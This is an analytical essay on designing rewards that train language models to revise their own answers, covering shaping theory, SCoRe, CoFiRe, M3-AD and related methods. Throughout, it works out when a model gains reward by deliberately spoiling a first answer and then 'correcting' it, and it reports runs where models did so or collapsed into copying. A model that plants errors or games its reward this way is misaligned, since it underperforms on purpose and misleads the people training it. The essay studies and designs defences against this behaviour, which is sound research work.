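The creative-writing reward in *OPERA* counts every rise in likelihood but none of the falls. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same flaw long before language models, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), when they trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The program seldom reached the goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but they didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

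The obvious remedy is to penalize movement away from the goal as much as movement towards it is rewarded. If an agent gains 10 points for moving ten meters towards the goal and loses 10 for moving ten meters away, it earns nothing by going in a circle. Likewise, a model that makes an error and then repairs it only regains the points it lost. Most rewards for self-correction apply this idea only partially.

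### Why detours cancel out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the remedy a general form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Every situation $s$ gets a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For the bicycle, this could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

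where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are best. They also proved that for any extra reward of a different form, there is some task in which it makes the wrong policy best.

The guarantee holds because the intermediate scores cancel. Without discounting, three moves earn $(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+(\Phi_3-\Phi_2)$, which equals $\Phi_3-\Phi_0$. The total depends only on the first and last scores, so a policy can't gain by going back and forth.

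Practical rewards easily lose this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards generated by language models, explains that its own rewards lack it because they leave out the discount and may include extra terms, such as penalties for stagnation. The paper adds that even a bonus an agent can collect only once can change which course of action earns the most. In two-attempt training, the model can collect a correction bonus only once per question, but that is enough to make a wrong first answer worthwhile.

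### The same sum with two answers

Before the model has answered, the quality of its answer is zero. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ again be 1 or 0 for a right or wrong first answer and revision. If the model earns the change in quality at both steps, its total is

$$(r_1 - 0) + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2$$

The first answer cancels out. A model that starts with an error misses a point at the first step and can at best win it back at the second. (Strictly, the theorem also sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, which would take $r_2$ away again. Leaving out that last charge just adds a reward for the final answer, which the designer wants anyway.)

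If only the second step earns reward, the total is the pure improvement reward, $r_2 - r_1$, under which the error costs nothing.

The reward that Kumar and colleagues wrote down for SCoRe combines these incentives. Collecting its terms gives

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the first answer's reward cancels out, which is why the payoff table for single outcomes had its threshold there. At $\alpha = 10$ a correct first answer subtracts 9 from the total. The designer could fix this by applying the same bonus to the step from no answer to the first answer, which adds $\alpha r_1$ and makes the total $r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$.

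| First answer → revision | Bonus for the revision only, α = 10 | Bonus for both steps, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| right → right (kept right) | 2 | 12 |
| wrong → right (fix) | 11 | 11 |
| right → wrong (break) | −9 | 1 |
| wrong → wrong (still wrong) | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus on both steps, a planted error costs the model a point even if the repair always works.

### What SCoRe's bonus did

Kumar and colleagues didn't add the bonus to the first step. They avoided the problem by crediting the first answer only with $r_1$.

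In Kumar and colleagues' ablation on MATH, the bonus raised final accuracy from 62.6% to 64.4% and left first-answer accuracy at 60.0%. That is a gain of nine problems out of 500, so much of it could be due to chance. The equal first-answer scores are more informative because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward from each run. If that reward included the bonus, this selection would have favored any checkpoint that raised its reward by giving wrong first answers and then correcting them.

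On average, the bonus multiplies the weight of the revision by 11, relative to both the first answer and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The first answer's reward, $r_1$, is fixed before the revision begins, so a right revision earns 11 more than a wrong one whether the first answer was right (1 against −10) or wrong (11 against 0). Without the bonus, the difference is 1. In the kind of policy-gradient training Kumar and colleagues used, a constant that doesn't depend on the revision has no average effect on how the model learns to revise. A plain reward of $11r_2$ for the revision should therefore have the same average effect, although the updates from individual samples would differ. Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as emphasizing revisions that change whether the answer is right, but they didn't test the plain reward.

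The extra weight could still affect first answers indirectly, because the same network writes both the first answers and the revisions. The coding results are consistent with this. After training on one set of short programming problems, the model got 52.4% of HumanEval right on its first attempt, compared with 53.7% before training. Its final accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the first-attempt drop amounts to two problems, too few to show that training did harm. But first answers on HumanEval didn't improve, while those on MATH improved by 7.4 points during training. The heavy weight on revisions may have limited how much the model learned about first attempts, or the skills it learned may not have carried over to a different test. Training on code without the bonus would help to separate these explanations, but Kumar and colleagues ran their ablations only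 on MATH.

### SCoRe in other hands

Abbasloo and Cheng reimplemented SCoRe with $\alpha = 10$ to compare it with their own method. They trained two open models, with three runs each, and measured first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After SCoRe | Their other trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 55.3% | 54.1–55.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0% | 32.9% | 36.9–37.1% |

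First answers improved in both models, so the large bonus didn't push them below their starting level. On Qwen3-8B, SCoRe did about as well as the other methods. On Gemma-2 9B, it scored about four points lower than they did, and its standard deviation across runs was 3.7 points, compared with at most 0.5 for the others.

The Gemma shortfall has at least one innocent explanation. SCoRe's first stage, which took up half of the training, holds first answers close to the original model's. Gemma's first answers had about ten points to gain and Qwen's had about two, so losing half of the training time could matter much more for Gemma. Gemma's first attempts during SCoRe training were also in an unreadable format 4.8% to 5.4% of the time, while every other failure rate that Abbasloo and Cheng report was below 2%. An unreadable answer scores zero and is easy to repair, so it would make a convenient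 manufactured error. But it is also a common fault in a model that is still learning a format, and the results don't show that the failures became more frequent because they earned reward.

It also matters whether the bonus reinforced the first answer in these runs. Abbasloo and Cheng write that rewards were "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each turn received only its own reward, as in the original, or that the first turn also received all of the second turn's reward. Under the second reading, a right first answer would earn less expected reward than a wrong one whenever the repair and break rates added up to more than about 18%. They trained on questions that the original model got right at most 60% of the time, which left plenty of errors to repair. The improvement in first answers fits the first reading better, but a policy can also fail to find an exploit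 that would increase its reward.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested final answers after an opposing argument rather than after SCoRe's own instruction to look again, so their results provide little evidence about whether the bonus improved self-correction.

In *Lifted State Policy Optimization*, Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026) also trained three Qwen3.5 models with SCoRe for comparison. Accuracy without revision was 4.1 to 4.8 points higher than in the untrained models and slightly higher than with GRPO. None of the experiments described here clearly shows SCoRe causing models to spoil their first answers.

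### A fixed prize for any improvement

The chart reward that Tang and colleagues designed departs from the theorem in another way, because its bonus $\eta$ is the same for any improvement, however small. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two scores and $w$ is the weight on the first one, the reward is

$$R_2 + w R_1 + \eta \quad \text{if } R_2 > R_1$$

and the same without $\eta$ otherwise.

Suppose a model can write a program that scores $q$, and can either submit it twice or first submit a version that scores $d$ less. The weaker first program costs $wd$ and earns $\eta$. It increases the total reward whenever

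$$d < \frac{\eta}{w}$$

With a bonus of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, this gives the limit of 0.2 mentioned earlier. The table shows the totals for a model whose best program scores 0.85.

| First score | Second score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.275 |
| 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.370 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.350 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.275 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.200 |

A model gains the most reward by planting the smallest flaw that the grader can detect, such as a single wrong label. Text is one of the four features that the grader averages, so one wrong label out of five lowers the text score by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.05. At a weight of 0.5, the model loses 0.025 for the error, and it gains 0.1 for correcting it.

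Raising the weight narrows the range of profitable flaws but doesn't eliminate it. Flaws below 0.125 are profitable at a weight of 0.8, and flaws below 0.1 at a weight of 1. When scores can vary continuously, a fixed prize always makes some sufficiently small flaw profitable. When answers are simply right or wrong, the smallest possible flaw lowers the score by a whole point, so no flaw is profitable as long as the prize $\eta$ is no larger than the weight $w$.

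A designer could require a minimum improvement before awarding the prize. The minimum would have to be at least $\eta/w$, or 0.2 in this example, to remove the profit. Tang and colleagues used a minimum of 0.02 when they selected successful corrections for the earlier imitation training, because they found that a gain of this size was visible in the chart. A minimum ten times as large would exclude many real corrections.

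Making the bonus proportional to the improvement works better. The reward is then $R_2 + wR_1 + \eta(R_2 - R_1)$, so the first score's coefficient is $w - \eta$. Planting a flaw of any size in the first attempt lowers the total reward if $\eta$ is smaller than $w$, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal. With $w = 0.5$, setting $\eta = 0.1$ would be well within the limit.

With the fixed prize and a weight of 0.5, Tang and colleagues' model mostly copied its first programs instead of planting small flaws to correct later. The reward still allowed that exploit, and a model might find it if it trained for longer or varied its revisions more.

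### An outside baseline

Mehrab and colleagues combine two protections in their reward for drawing boxes around parts of objects. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the overlap scores of the first and final boxes, and let $B$ be the score of the box drawn by SAM3, the separate image model. The bonus for improvement is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; R_2 - \max(R_1, B)\bigr)$$

The final box has to be better than both the model's first box and SAM3's. The model also earns $R_1$ directly for the first box and $R_2$ for the final one, and if the final box is worse than the first, it loses the difference. Overlap counts double in the full reward, but this doesn't affect the comparisons below.

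Suppose the model's best box scores 0.8 and SAM3's box scores 0.7. The model can draw its best box both times, or it can miss the part completely at first and then draw its best box.

| Does the first box earn its own reward? | Does the final box have to beat SAM3? | Total with a good first box | Total with a spoiled first box |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 1.6 | 1.6 |
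| no | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| no | no | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The comparison with SAM3 shrinks the bonus for the spoiled version from 0.8 to 0.1, and spoiling the first box loses 0.8 of the separate reward for that box. In this example, the honest policy earns more only when both the comparison and the separate reward are used. Without the comparison, the two policies tie because the bonus offsets the lost reward for the first box, as in the theorem. With the comparison alone, spoiling still earns an extra 0.1.

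The baseline discourages first boxes that score below SAM3's, including total misses, but gives the model no reason to score higher than SAM3 on the first try. If the first box scores 0.7 instead of 0.8, the model loses 0.1 for the first box and gains 0.1 for the improvement. The total stays at 1.6 for any first score between 0.7 and 0.8. Below SAM3's score, each further point of lost overlap lowers the reward by a point.

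The floor depends on SAM3's accuracy. SAM3's masks averaged 71% on the test images that most resemble the part-focused training data, but 33% on parts in PascalPart, a more varied collection. If SAM3 finds nothing in an image, Mehrab and colleagues set $B$ to zero, so a complete miss followed by a good box earns as much as two good boxes. They suggest a fixed number as an alternative baseline but didn't test it. A fixed number would set the same floor for every image, however hard the image.

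The improvement bonuses for accurate coordinates and a well-placed point have no outside baseline. The model could misplace its first point without changing the box, then correct it, and earn the same total as if it had placed the point correctly both times. The reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages the error.

With an outside baseline, many genuine corrections also earn no bonus. In two examples from partway through training, the model improved the score of a box around a cat's torso from 0.60 to 0.71 and that of a box around a cow's head from 0.48 to 0.60. If SAM3 had scored 0.71 on both images, neither correction would have earned a bonus. The final boxes would still have earned more than the initial ones through their own scores.

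### Improvement from a draft the reward can't reach

The reward in *Lifted State Policy Optimization* leaves out the step to the first answer, yet training gives the model no direct incentive to write bad ones. A learned scorer assigns each answer an "energy", which is lower for better answers. Starting from a draft, the policy can revise it, switch to a different approach or stop. Each change earns the drop in energy, minus a charge for the amount of text changed and another for taking a step. Zhuang and colleagues show that the rewards for a whole sequence add up to

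$$E_{\text{draft}} - E_{\text{final}} - \text{costs}$$

The policy loses reward for detours between the draft and the final answer. If one revision raises the energy from 0.4 to 0.7 and the next brings it back to 0.4, the energy changes cancel, but the penalties for two steps and two edits remain.

The draft's energy doesn't cancel, though, so a model can earn more by starting from a worse draft. In tests on Qwen3.5-27B, direct answers had an average energy of about 0.40 after training, and final answers reached about 0.20, which leaves about 0.20 to earn before costs. If the draft had an energy of 0.80, the same final answer would earn about 0.60.

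Zhuang and colleagues prevent this incentive from affecting the drafts. During each update, they hold fixed the processes that produce drafts and propose new text, so the reward trains only the choice between revising, switching and stopping. Separately, they take the lowest-energy answer from each sequence and train the model to produce it directly from the question. This pushes drafts towards the best answer the model has found. Direct accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 65.9% to 71.8%, about the same as the 71.9% reached by a comparison method that reflects on its answer at test time.

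The cancellation also limits the damage from a faulty scorer. If no energy is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the total for a sequence is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, however many steps it has, because only the draft's energy and the final one remain. The middle terms cancel only if the scorer stays the same throughout, and Zhuang and colleagues freeze theirs before training the policy. A frozen scorer can still reward a bad final answer if it scores that answer too favorably.

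### What full cancellation gives up

When only net improvement is credited, a model gains nothing from manufacturing an error if a fall in quality lowers the reward as much as an equal rise increases it, the same scorer grades every answer, and the sum of these changes starts before the first answer. If the sum starts at the first answer, training has to keep the reward from reinforcing that answer, as Zhuang and colleagues do.

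But when the same total reward reinforces both answers, full cancellation also removes the reason for adding a correction bonus. Correcting a wrong answer then earns no more reward than keeping a right one, so a model can do at least as well by giving its best answer first and copying it. The theorem also implies this, because if a reward never changes which policies are best, a copying policy that was already among the best stays there.

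Shaping can still help a model learn faster by rewarding progress long before a task ends. This matters when steering a bicycle to a goal takes thousands of small movements. A two-attempt episode has only one intermediate answer, so the extra reward comes only slightly earlier than the final one. Longer sequences may benefit more. Zhuang and colleagues allowed up to six steps and found that removing the reward for progress reduced the net gain more than removing any other component.

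Kumar and colleagues' run with a discount factor of 0.8 and $\alpha = 1$, in which the model collapsed into repeating its first answers, came close to full cancellation. The reward credited to the first attempt was

$$r_1 + 0.8\,(r_2 + r_2 - r_1) = 0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2$$

Almost all of it depended on the final answer.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar loss in a model that had already learned to revise. They continued its training with two different rewards. One scored only the second program, and the other added the 0.1 bonus and a weight of 0.5 on the first program. With the first reward, the model repeated its first program in 21.6% of cases, and its score rose from 83.7 to 86.0 between attempts. With the second, it repeated its first program in 81.1% of cases, and its score slipped from 83.7 to 83.5. The model mostly copied even though the terms of the second reward didn't cancel exactly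 and planting small flaws to fix would still have increased it.

Even if the designer credits each answer separately, applying the full bonus at both steps removes the extra incentive to improve the revision. In SCoRe, the bonus gave the revision 11 times its ordinary weight and left the first answer's weight at 1. A matching bonus for the first answer would raise its weight to 11 too, so the revision would count no more than the first answer, as it did before Kumar and colleagues added the bonus.

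## Scoring the first answer and the revision separately

A developer can give revisions extra weight without rewarding the mistakes they repair if each reward applies to only part of the output. Credit routing means deciding which part each reward may reinforce. The reward for a repair applies to the text containing the repair, and the first answer is rewarded only for being right.

In the earlier group of four attempts, three were right throughout, one contained an error that the model then fixed, and $\alpha$ was 10. Scoring each whole output with a single total gave the wrong first answer the same advantage as the repair, +1.7. If GRPO scores the first answers on their own, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the wrong one gets an advantage of about −1.7 and each right one about +0.6. The repair keeps its +1.7. Training then makes the error less likely and the repair more likely, however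 large the bonus.

### Holding the first answer in place

SCoRe gives each attempt its own reward, but in an earlier training stage, Kumar and colleagues reward only the revision and penalize the first answer for moving away from the original model's. This penalty has a weight of 0.1 on mathematics and 0.25 on code, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty on drift. In the earlier example, the ordinary penalty for switching from a rare slip to a constant error was less than 0.05. The higher weights raise it to about 0.46 on mathematics and 1.15 on code, which is substantial when a correct revision earns a reward of 1.

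This stage is mainly meant to prevent behaviour collapse. If the first answer can't change much, the model can raise its reward only by revising better. The second stage drops the strong penalty and trains both attempts. A model trained without the first stage scored 59.2% on its first attempt at MATH problems and 61.4% on its second, compared with 60.0% and 64.4% for the full method.

The penalty can backfire in a model that rarely changes its answer. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried SCoRe's first stage on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the reward fell to zero. When this model's second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A penalty that keeps the first program from changing during training therefore keeps the second from changing too. To test this explanation,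 they first trained the model on pairs of programs that differed, and the reward no longer collapsed, even with a penalty weight of 0.25.

Their own method drops the penalty and goes back to one reward for both programs, $(r_2 - r_1) + w\,r_1$. With $w = 0$, this rewards only improvement, and they report that training often raised the reward by making the first program worse. This adds a coding example to the thin evidence from text tasks. With $w = 0.5$, the quality of the first programs did not fall. If each program simply passes or fails, keeping a right one scores 0.5 and fixing a wrong one scores 1, so planting an error would still raise the expected reward if the repair succeeded more than half the time. The trained Qwen model repaired only about 20% of its wrong programs and broke 4% of its right ones. At those rates, a right first program scored about 0.26 more on average than a wrong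 one, but that advantage could disappear for a model that was better at repairs.

### Several revisions of one first answer

Tang and colleagues, whose chart model spoiled its first programs to collect a bonus, trained the revisions without reinforcing the first program. For each chart, the model writes one first program and then eight revisions of it. GRPO compares the revisions with one another and updates the model only on their text.

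This also makes the comparison fairer. In the group of four above, the three revisions that kept a right answer each got about −0.6 only because the fourth attempt had an error to fix. Over many groups these differences largely average out, but they add noise. When all the revisions start from the same program, a revision scores above average only if it is better than the others.

| What GRPO trained | First score | Final score | Improved | Got worse | Repeated first program |
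|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs together | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Revisions only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Revisions on half the samples, single programs on the rest | 82.7 | 83.4 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 63.0% |
| Revisions only, then both together | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |

Training only the revisions improved 14.4% of charts between attempts, compared with 3.4% in joint training. It also made more charts worse, so the net improvement was 6.0% of charts, compared with 0.8%. The final score was still 1.3 points lower than in joint training because the first programs were weaker.

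The third row shows that credit routing doesn't prevent behaviour collapse. In that run, first programs got no reward for later repairs, yet the model repeated its first program more often than under joint training. Tang and colleagues attribute copying to the starting model's poor revisions, but the run that trained only revisions began with the same model and mostly avoided copying. The model in the third row may have copied more because it had half as much practice at revising and wrote better first programs.

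The two-stage version had the best final score and kept most of the correction. Its second stage again gives both programs the same credit, but bases it only on the final program's score, with no bonus, so the model has little reason to spoil the first program. This version trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) in each stage. If the other runs had only one epoch in total, some of its lead may come from the extra training.

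The published model used this two-stage method with an added reward from a model that judges how the charts look. It scored 83.5 on its first program and 84.8 on its second. A version that Tang and colleagues trained to write only one program scored 84.3, so learning to revise lowered the first program's score by 0.8 points but made the final score 0.5 points higher.

*REVES* (2026) also keeps wrong answers out of the text that training reinforces. It collects failed attempts from sequences that later succeeded and presents each one as a prompt for a single revision. Because the failed attempt is part of the prompt, the model gets no credit for producing it. But stored failures can become outdated as the model changes, whereas Tang and colleagues sample a new first program each time.

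### Comparing answers within each stage

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-R1*, train a model to answer questions about long videos in stages. The model first answers the question and picks out some frames. It then answers again from those frames alone, without seeing its first answer. Finally, it compares the two answers, searches the video again and decides on a final answer. The researchers train all the stages together but calculate a separate advantage for each.

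The first answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second earns 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 for stating that the frames don't show enough. The final answer earns 1 if right and loses a point if it is wrong and either earlier answer was right. GRPO compares each answer only with others from the same stage. Otherwise, answers from a stage with generally high rewards could look good merely because the other stages score lower.

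On LongVideoBench, the full method scored 59.7% on first answers and 62.5% on final ones. A version that pooled the three stages when calculating advantages scored 62.1% and 61.4%. When advantages were calculated separately for each stage, final accuracy was 1.1 points higher and first-answer accuracy was 2.4 points lower. The pooled version seems to have kept a separate reward for each answer, so this experiment doesn't test whether rewarding first answers for later corrections would have made those first answers worse.

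Separate credit also didn't guarantee better first answers on Video-MME. Reflect-R1 got 60.3% of them right, compared with 61.0% for the untrained model it started from, although the two models used different procedures.

### CoFiRe's added protections

The most heavily protected design is CoFiRe, which Lin and colleagues developed for their video model. After giving its first answer, the model decides whether to look at the footage again, then confirms or changes the answer.

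A right first answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The later stages earn 1 for correcting a wrong answer, lose 1.5 for making a right answer wrong, and lose 0.2 for replacing one wrong answer with another. Each score reinforces only its own stages, apart from small rewards for correct format and penalties for effort. A right first answer is therefore worth at least one point more than a wrong one, however well the model corrects errors later.

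During training, the model writes a revision even when its routing decision is to trust the first answer, and that decision receives the revision's score. The model can therefore get credit for trusting a wrong answer if the revision fixes it, even though it would never write that revision in normal use.

CoFiRe adds a floor on first-answer accuracy, set ten percentage points below that of a frozen reference model. If accuracy drops below the floor, first answers count for more. Their weight is $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after each batch:

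$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\text{reference accuracy} - 0.10 - \text{first-answer accuracy})$$

Both accuracies are running averages, and $\lambda$ stays between 0 and 5. Suppose the reference model gets 58% right and the policy's first answers drop to 43%, five points below the floor. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.005 per step, and the weight of first answers doubles after 200 steps.

The floor covers average accuracy, so a model could stay above it while forgetting how to answer particular questions. CoFiRe therefore anchors individual answers as well. An extra term trains the policy to choose the same option as the reference model, but only when the reference model answered the training question correctly. A milder penalty keeps the policy's choice of option close to the starting model's, and a looser one applies in the later stages.

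The last protection deals with conflicts between the two kinds of learning. Let $g_p$ be the direction in parameter space that would improve the first-answer objective fastest, and let $g_r$ be the same for revision. If they conflict, CoFiRe removes the part of $g_r$ that points against $g_p$:

$$g_r' = g_r - \min\left(0,\ \frac{g_r \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right) g_p$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with $g_p = (1, 0)$ and $g_r = (-0.5, 1)$. The correction changes $g_r$ to $(0, 1)$, so training on revision still adjusts the second parameter but no longer undoes progress on the first. The rule never weakens $g_p$ to help revision. To save computation, Lin and colleagues estimate the size of the correction from 16 small groups of parameters near the top of the network and apply it to the whole model, so they can miss conflicts elsewhere.

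### What CoFiRe gained

Lin and colleagues compared CoFiRe with an outcome reward plus a correction bonus that were both applied to the whole output. Each cell below gives first-answer accuracy, then final accuracy.

| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4% → 60.1% | 65.9% → 65.5% | 58.3% → 57.6% |
| Outcome reward and bonus | 60.3% → 60.8% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 57.9% → 61.2% |
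| CoFiRe | 64.2% → 64.5% | 69.9% → 71.2% | 62.3% → 65.2% |

Across the three benchmarks, CoFiRe beat the outcome reward by an average of 4.1 points on first answers and 3.7 points on final answers. Lin and colleagues say that the outcome reward caused "confidence erosion", meaning less reliable first answers. But first answers stagnated, and the largest drop on any benchmark was 0.4 points. These figures don't show that the model planted errors.

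CoFiRe didn't make the model much better at correcting itself either, and its advantage came from having fewer errors to repair. On Video-MME, it chose to search for new frames on 424 questions, where it fixed 56 wrong answers and broke 47 right ones. It repaired 26.3% of its wrong first answers on those questions, compared with 26.6% for the model trained on the outcome reward, which chose for itself which questions to search on.

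Lin and colleagues also added the parts of CoFiRe one at a time and measured accuracy on Video-MME.

| Version | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward and bonus | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| + separate credit for the first answer | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| + training on verified reference answers | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| + accuracy floor | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| + penalty for drift in the choice of option | 62.3% | 62.3% |
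| + scores for fixes, breaks and swaps | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| + removal of conflicting gradients | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| + looser penalty on later stages and more practice on hard questions (full CoFiRe) | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Full CoFiRe without removal of conflicting gradients | 63.5% | 64.0% |

Separate credit accounts for only 0.7 of the 3.9 points gained on first answers. With one run per version, a difference that small could be due to chance. The order in which protections are added also matters, since one may add less when others are already in place. Removing conflicting gradients added 1.2 points when it was introduced, but taking it out of the full method lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

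The floor made almost no difference, perhaps because it was never triggered. It was ten points below the reference model's accuracy, and the outcome reward alone had barely lowered first-answer accuracy. These runs therefore can't show how well the floor would work on a model that had started to spoil its first answers.

Training on verified reference answers gave the largest gain of any single step. It also gives the model direct supervised practice on the 58% of training questions that the reference model got right, so some of the gain may come from that practice rather than from preventing damage.

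### Both stages share parameters

Credit routing controls which words a reward reinforces, but the same parameters produce every word. An update that makes a revision more likely can therefore change first answers too, including answers to questions outside the current batch.

Training only the revision sometimes improves the first answer too. This happened when Kumar and colleagues trained only second attempts, without their first-stage penalty. When Tang and colleagues trained only revisions, the score for first programs rose from 75.2 to 79.8. In a similar run by Cho and colleagues, the share of Qwen's first programs that passed every test rose from 9.0% to 46.4%. Much of that rise was probably skill the model already had, since the original model scored 43.8% when shown three worked examples.

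*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with one objective for answering and another for revising, and then tried each objective alone. Training only on revision raised the correction rate but made first attempts substantially less accurate. Accuracy can drop this way even when the model has no incentive to fail first, so a drop in first-answer accuracy doesn't prove that a model is gaming its reward.

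One remedy is to use separate models for answering and revising. Cho and colleagues tested an older version of this method, in which a second model corrected the first one's programs. The corrector fixed 11.2% of all programs and broke 6.2%, so accuracy rose from 43.8% to 48.8%. Their single model reached 54.2%, though it was trained with reinforcement learning and the corrector was trained on examples. With two models, training one can't overwrite the other's skills, but it can't improve them either, and the developer has to run both.

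### When only eventual success matters

Scoring the two answers separately can put too much weight on the first one if nobody uses that answer. *Learning to Correct* studies a model that tries a problem up to $K$ times, gets pass/fail feedback after each attempt, and stops at the first success. The goal is to succeed by the last attempt. The paper proves that rewarding each attempt equally for its own success gives the early attempts too much weight for this goal.

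The remedy is to multiply each attempt's credit by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail. If there are two attempts and the second has a 60% chance of succeeding, the first attempt's weight is 0.4. This equals $1-\rho$, the value of a correct first answer under an outcome reward when the model never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. That condition holds here because the model stops as soon as it succeeds.

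The weight on the first attempt shrinks as the model gets better at repairs, but a wrong first attempt never earns more than a right one. The model may therefore neglect its first attempt, but it gains nothing by deliberately getting it wrong. On MATH, the weighted version solved the most problems within two attempts, mainly because its second attempts were better. Equal weights favored success on the first attempt and used the fewest attempts. CoFiRe's floor instead gives first answers extra weight when they become unreliable, which makes sense if people will sometimes rely on them.

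### Finding the boundary in a reasoning trace

All of these designs depend on identifying where the first answer ends. The boundary is obvious in two-attempt training, but Kumar and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes made and corrected an error within a single attempt. In one example, on its second attempt at a minimization problem, the model concluded that no minimum existed, then called this an error and found the right value. The whole second attempt received a single reward, so training reinforced the false conclusion along with its correction.

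Tags can separate the parts of a trace. Han and colleagues teach their model to tag its first answer, its critique and any revised answer. When a training example contains a wrong first answer, the model reads it but doesn't learn to reproduce it. The first stage of reinforcement learning then updates only the answer and the critique. The second stage, which trains revision, applies one reward to the whole trace, including the first answer. Whether planting an error raises that reward therefore depends on how it scores a corrected answer compared with a right answer left alone.

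*Know When to Stop* (2026) divides a trace at the points where the model commits to an intermediate answer, and uses those answers to assign credit to each segment without a learned scorer. This could separate a wrong answer from a later correction. But the model controls where it states an answer, and many slips never appear in a stated answer. In the pen example, the model writes "80 × 3 = 210" and corrects it before giving any total for the charity. The slip and its correction fall in the same segment, so they would still share credit.

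## Charging for needless and harmful revisions

Credit routing doesn't stop a model from making useless or harmful revisions. A more direct remedy is to penalize revisions that don't improve the answer, as CoFiRe does when a model breaks a correct answer or swaps one wrong answer for another. Such penalties can remove the incentive for empty checks, but they don't stop the first answer from getting worse, and if they are too large, the model stops revising.

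### A fixed charge for reflection that doesn't help

*M3-AD* (2026) trains a model to inspect photographs of industrial products for defects. The model reasons about the image and reaches a verdict of defective or normal. It can answer at once, or first write a marked reflection that may change the verdict. Reflecting adds 1 to the reward if it corrects a wrong verdict, subtracts 1 if it makes a right one wrong, and subtracts 0.5 if it leaves the verdict unchanged, whether right or wrong. Answering without reflecting adds and subtracts nothing.

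The model also earns an accuracy reward for its final verdict, so the "total" column below adds 1 when that verdict is right. The total gives both rewards equal weight and leaves out smaller rewards for format and for the defect's type and location. The last column adds a reward for the first verdict, which the published method doesn't have.

| First verdict → final verdict | Reflection reward | Total | Total if a right first verdict also earns 1.5 |
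|---|---|---|---|
| right, no reflection | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| right → right | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| wrong → right | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| right → wrong | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| wrong → wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| wrong, no reflection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty check on a correct verdict lowers the total reward from 1 to 0.5, so the penalty does discourage padding. But a wrong verdict that the model then corrects receives 2, twice as much as a correct verdict left unchanged. GRPO applies the reward to the whole output, so it would reinforce the wrong verdict along with the correction.

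This exploit is especially easy when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose a model can tell defective products from normal ones 80% of the time. If it gives its honest verdict and doesn't reflect, it earns 0.8 on average. It could instead state the opposite of its conclusion, then "reflect" and switch. Only 20% of its first verdicts would be right, but its final verdicts would still be right 80% of the time. It would receive the bonus for a fix in those cases and the penalty for a break in the rest, for an average of 1.4.

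Rewarding a correct first verdict removes this incentive if the reward is larger than the bonus for a fix. The same threshold applies at any accuracy above 50%, because the staged policy loses the first-verdict reward exactly as often as it gains the bonus. The reward doesn't affect the decision to reflect, since the first verdict is already fixed by then.

*SRVAU-R1* (Zhao, Cao and Ye, 2026), which trains a model to recognize abnormal events in videos, makes the opposite choice and rewards the first answer as well as the revision. It uses the same values as *SRPO*, so with equal weights a planted error loses 0.25. But the model earns 0.25 for keeping a right answer and 0.25 for any correctly tagged reflection, so rechecking a right answer and keeping it earns 0.5 more than not rechecking. Even changing a right answer to a wrong one loses nothing compared with skipping the reflection, because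 the 0.25 for the tag cancels the 0.25 penalty. Most of the model's improvement came before this reward applied. On one set of surveillance videos, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 96.0% through imitation alone, and to 96.8% after reinforcement learning.

The results in *M3-AD* don't show whether its model planted errors. Reflection raised accuracy in all three industrial settings tested, but staged corrections would also raise it. It's also unclear how much the reflection reward helped. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model with different combinations of rewards.

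| Other rewards in use | Without the reflection reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| accuracy | 77.7% | 74.3% |
| consistency of format | 77.9% | 75.6% |
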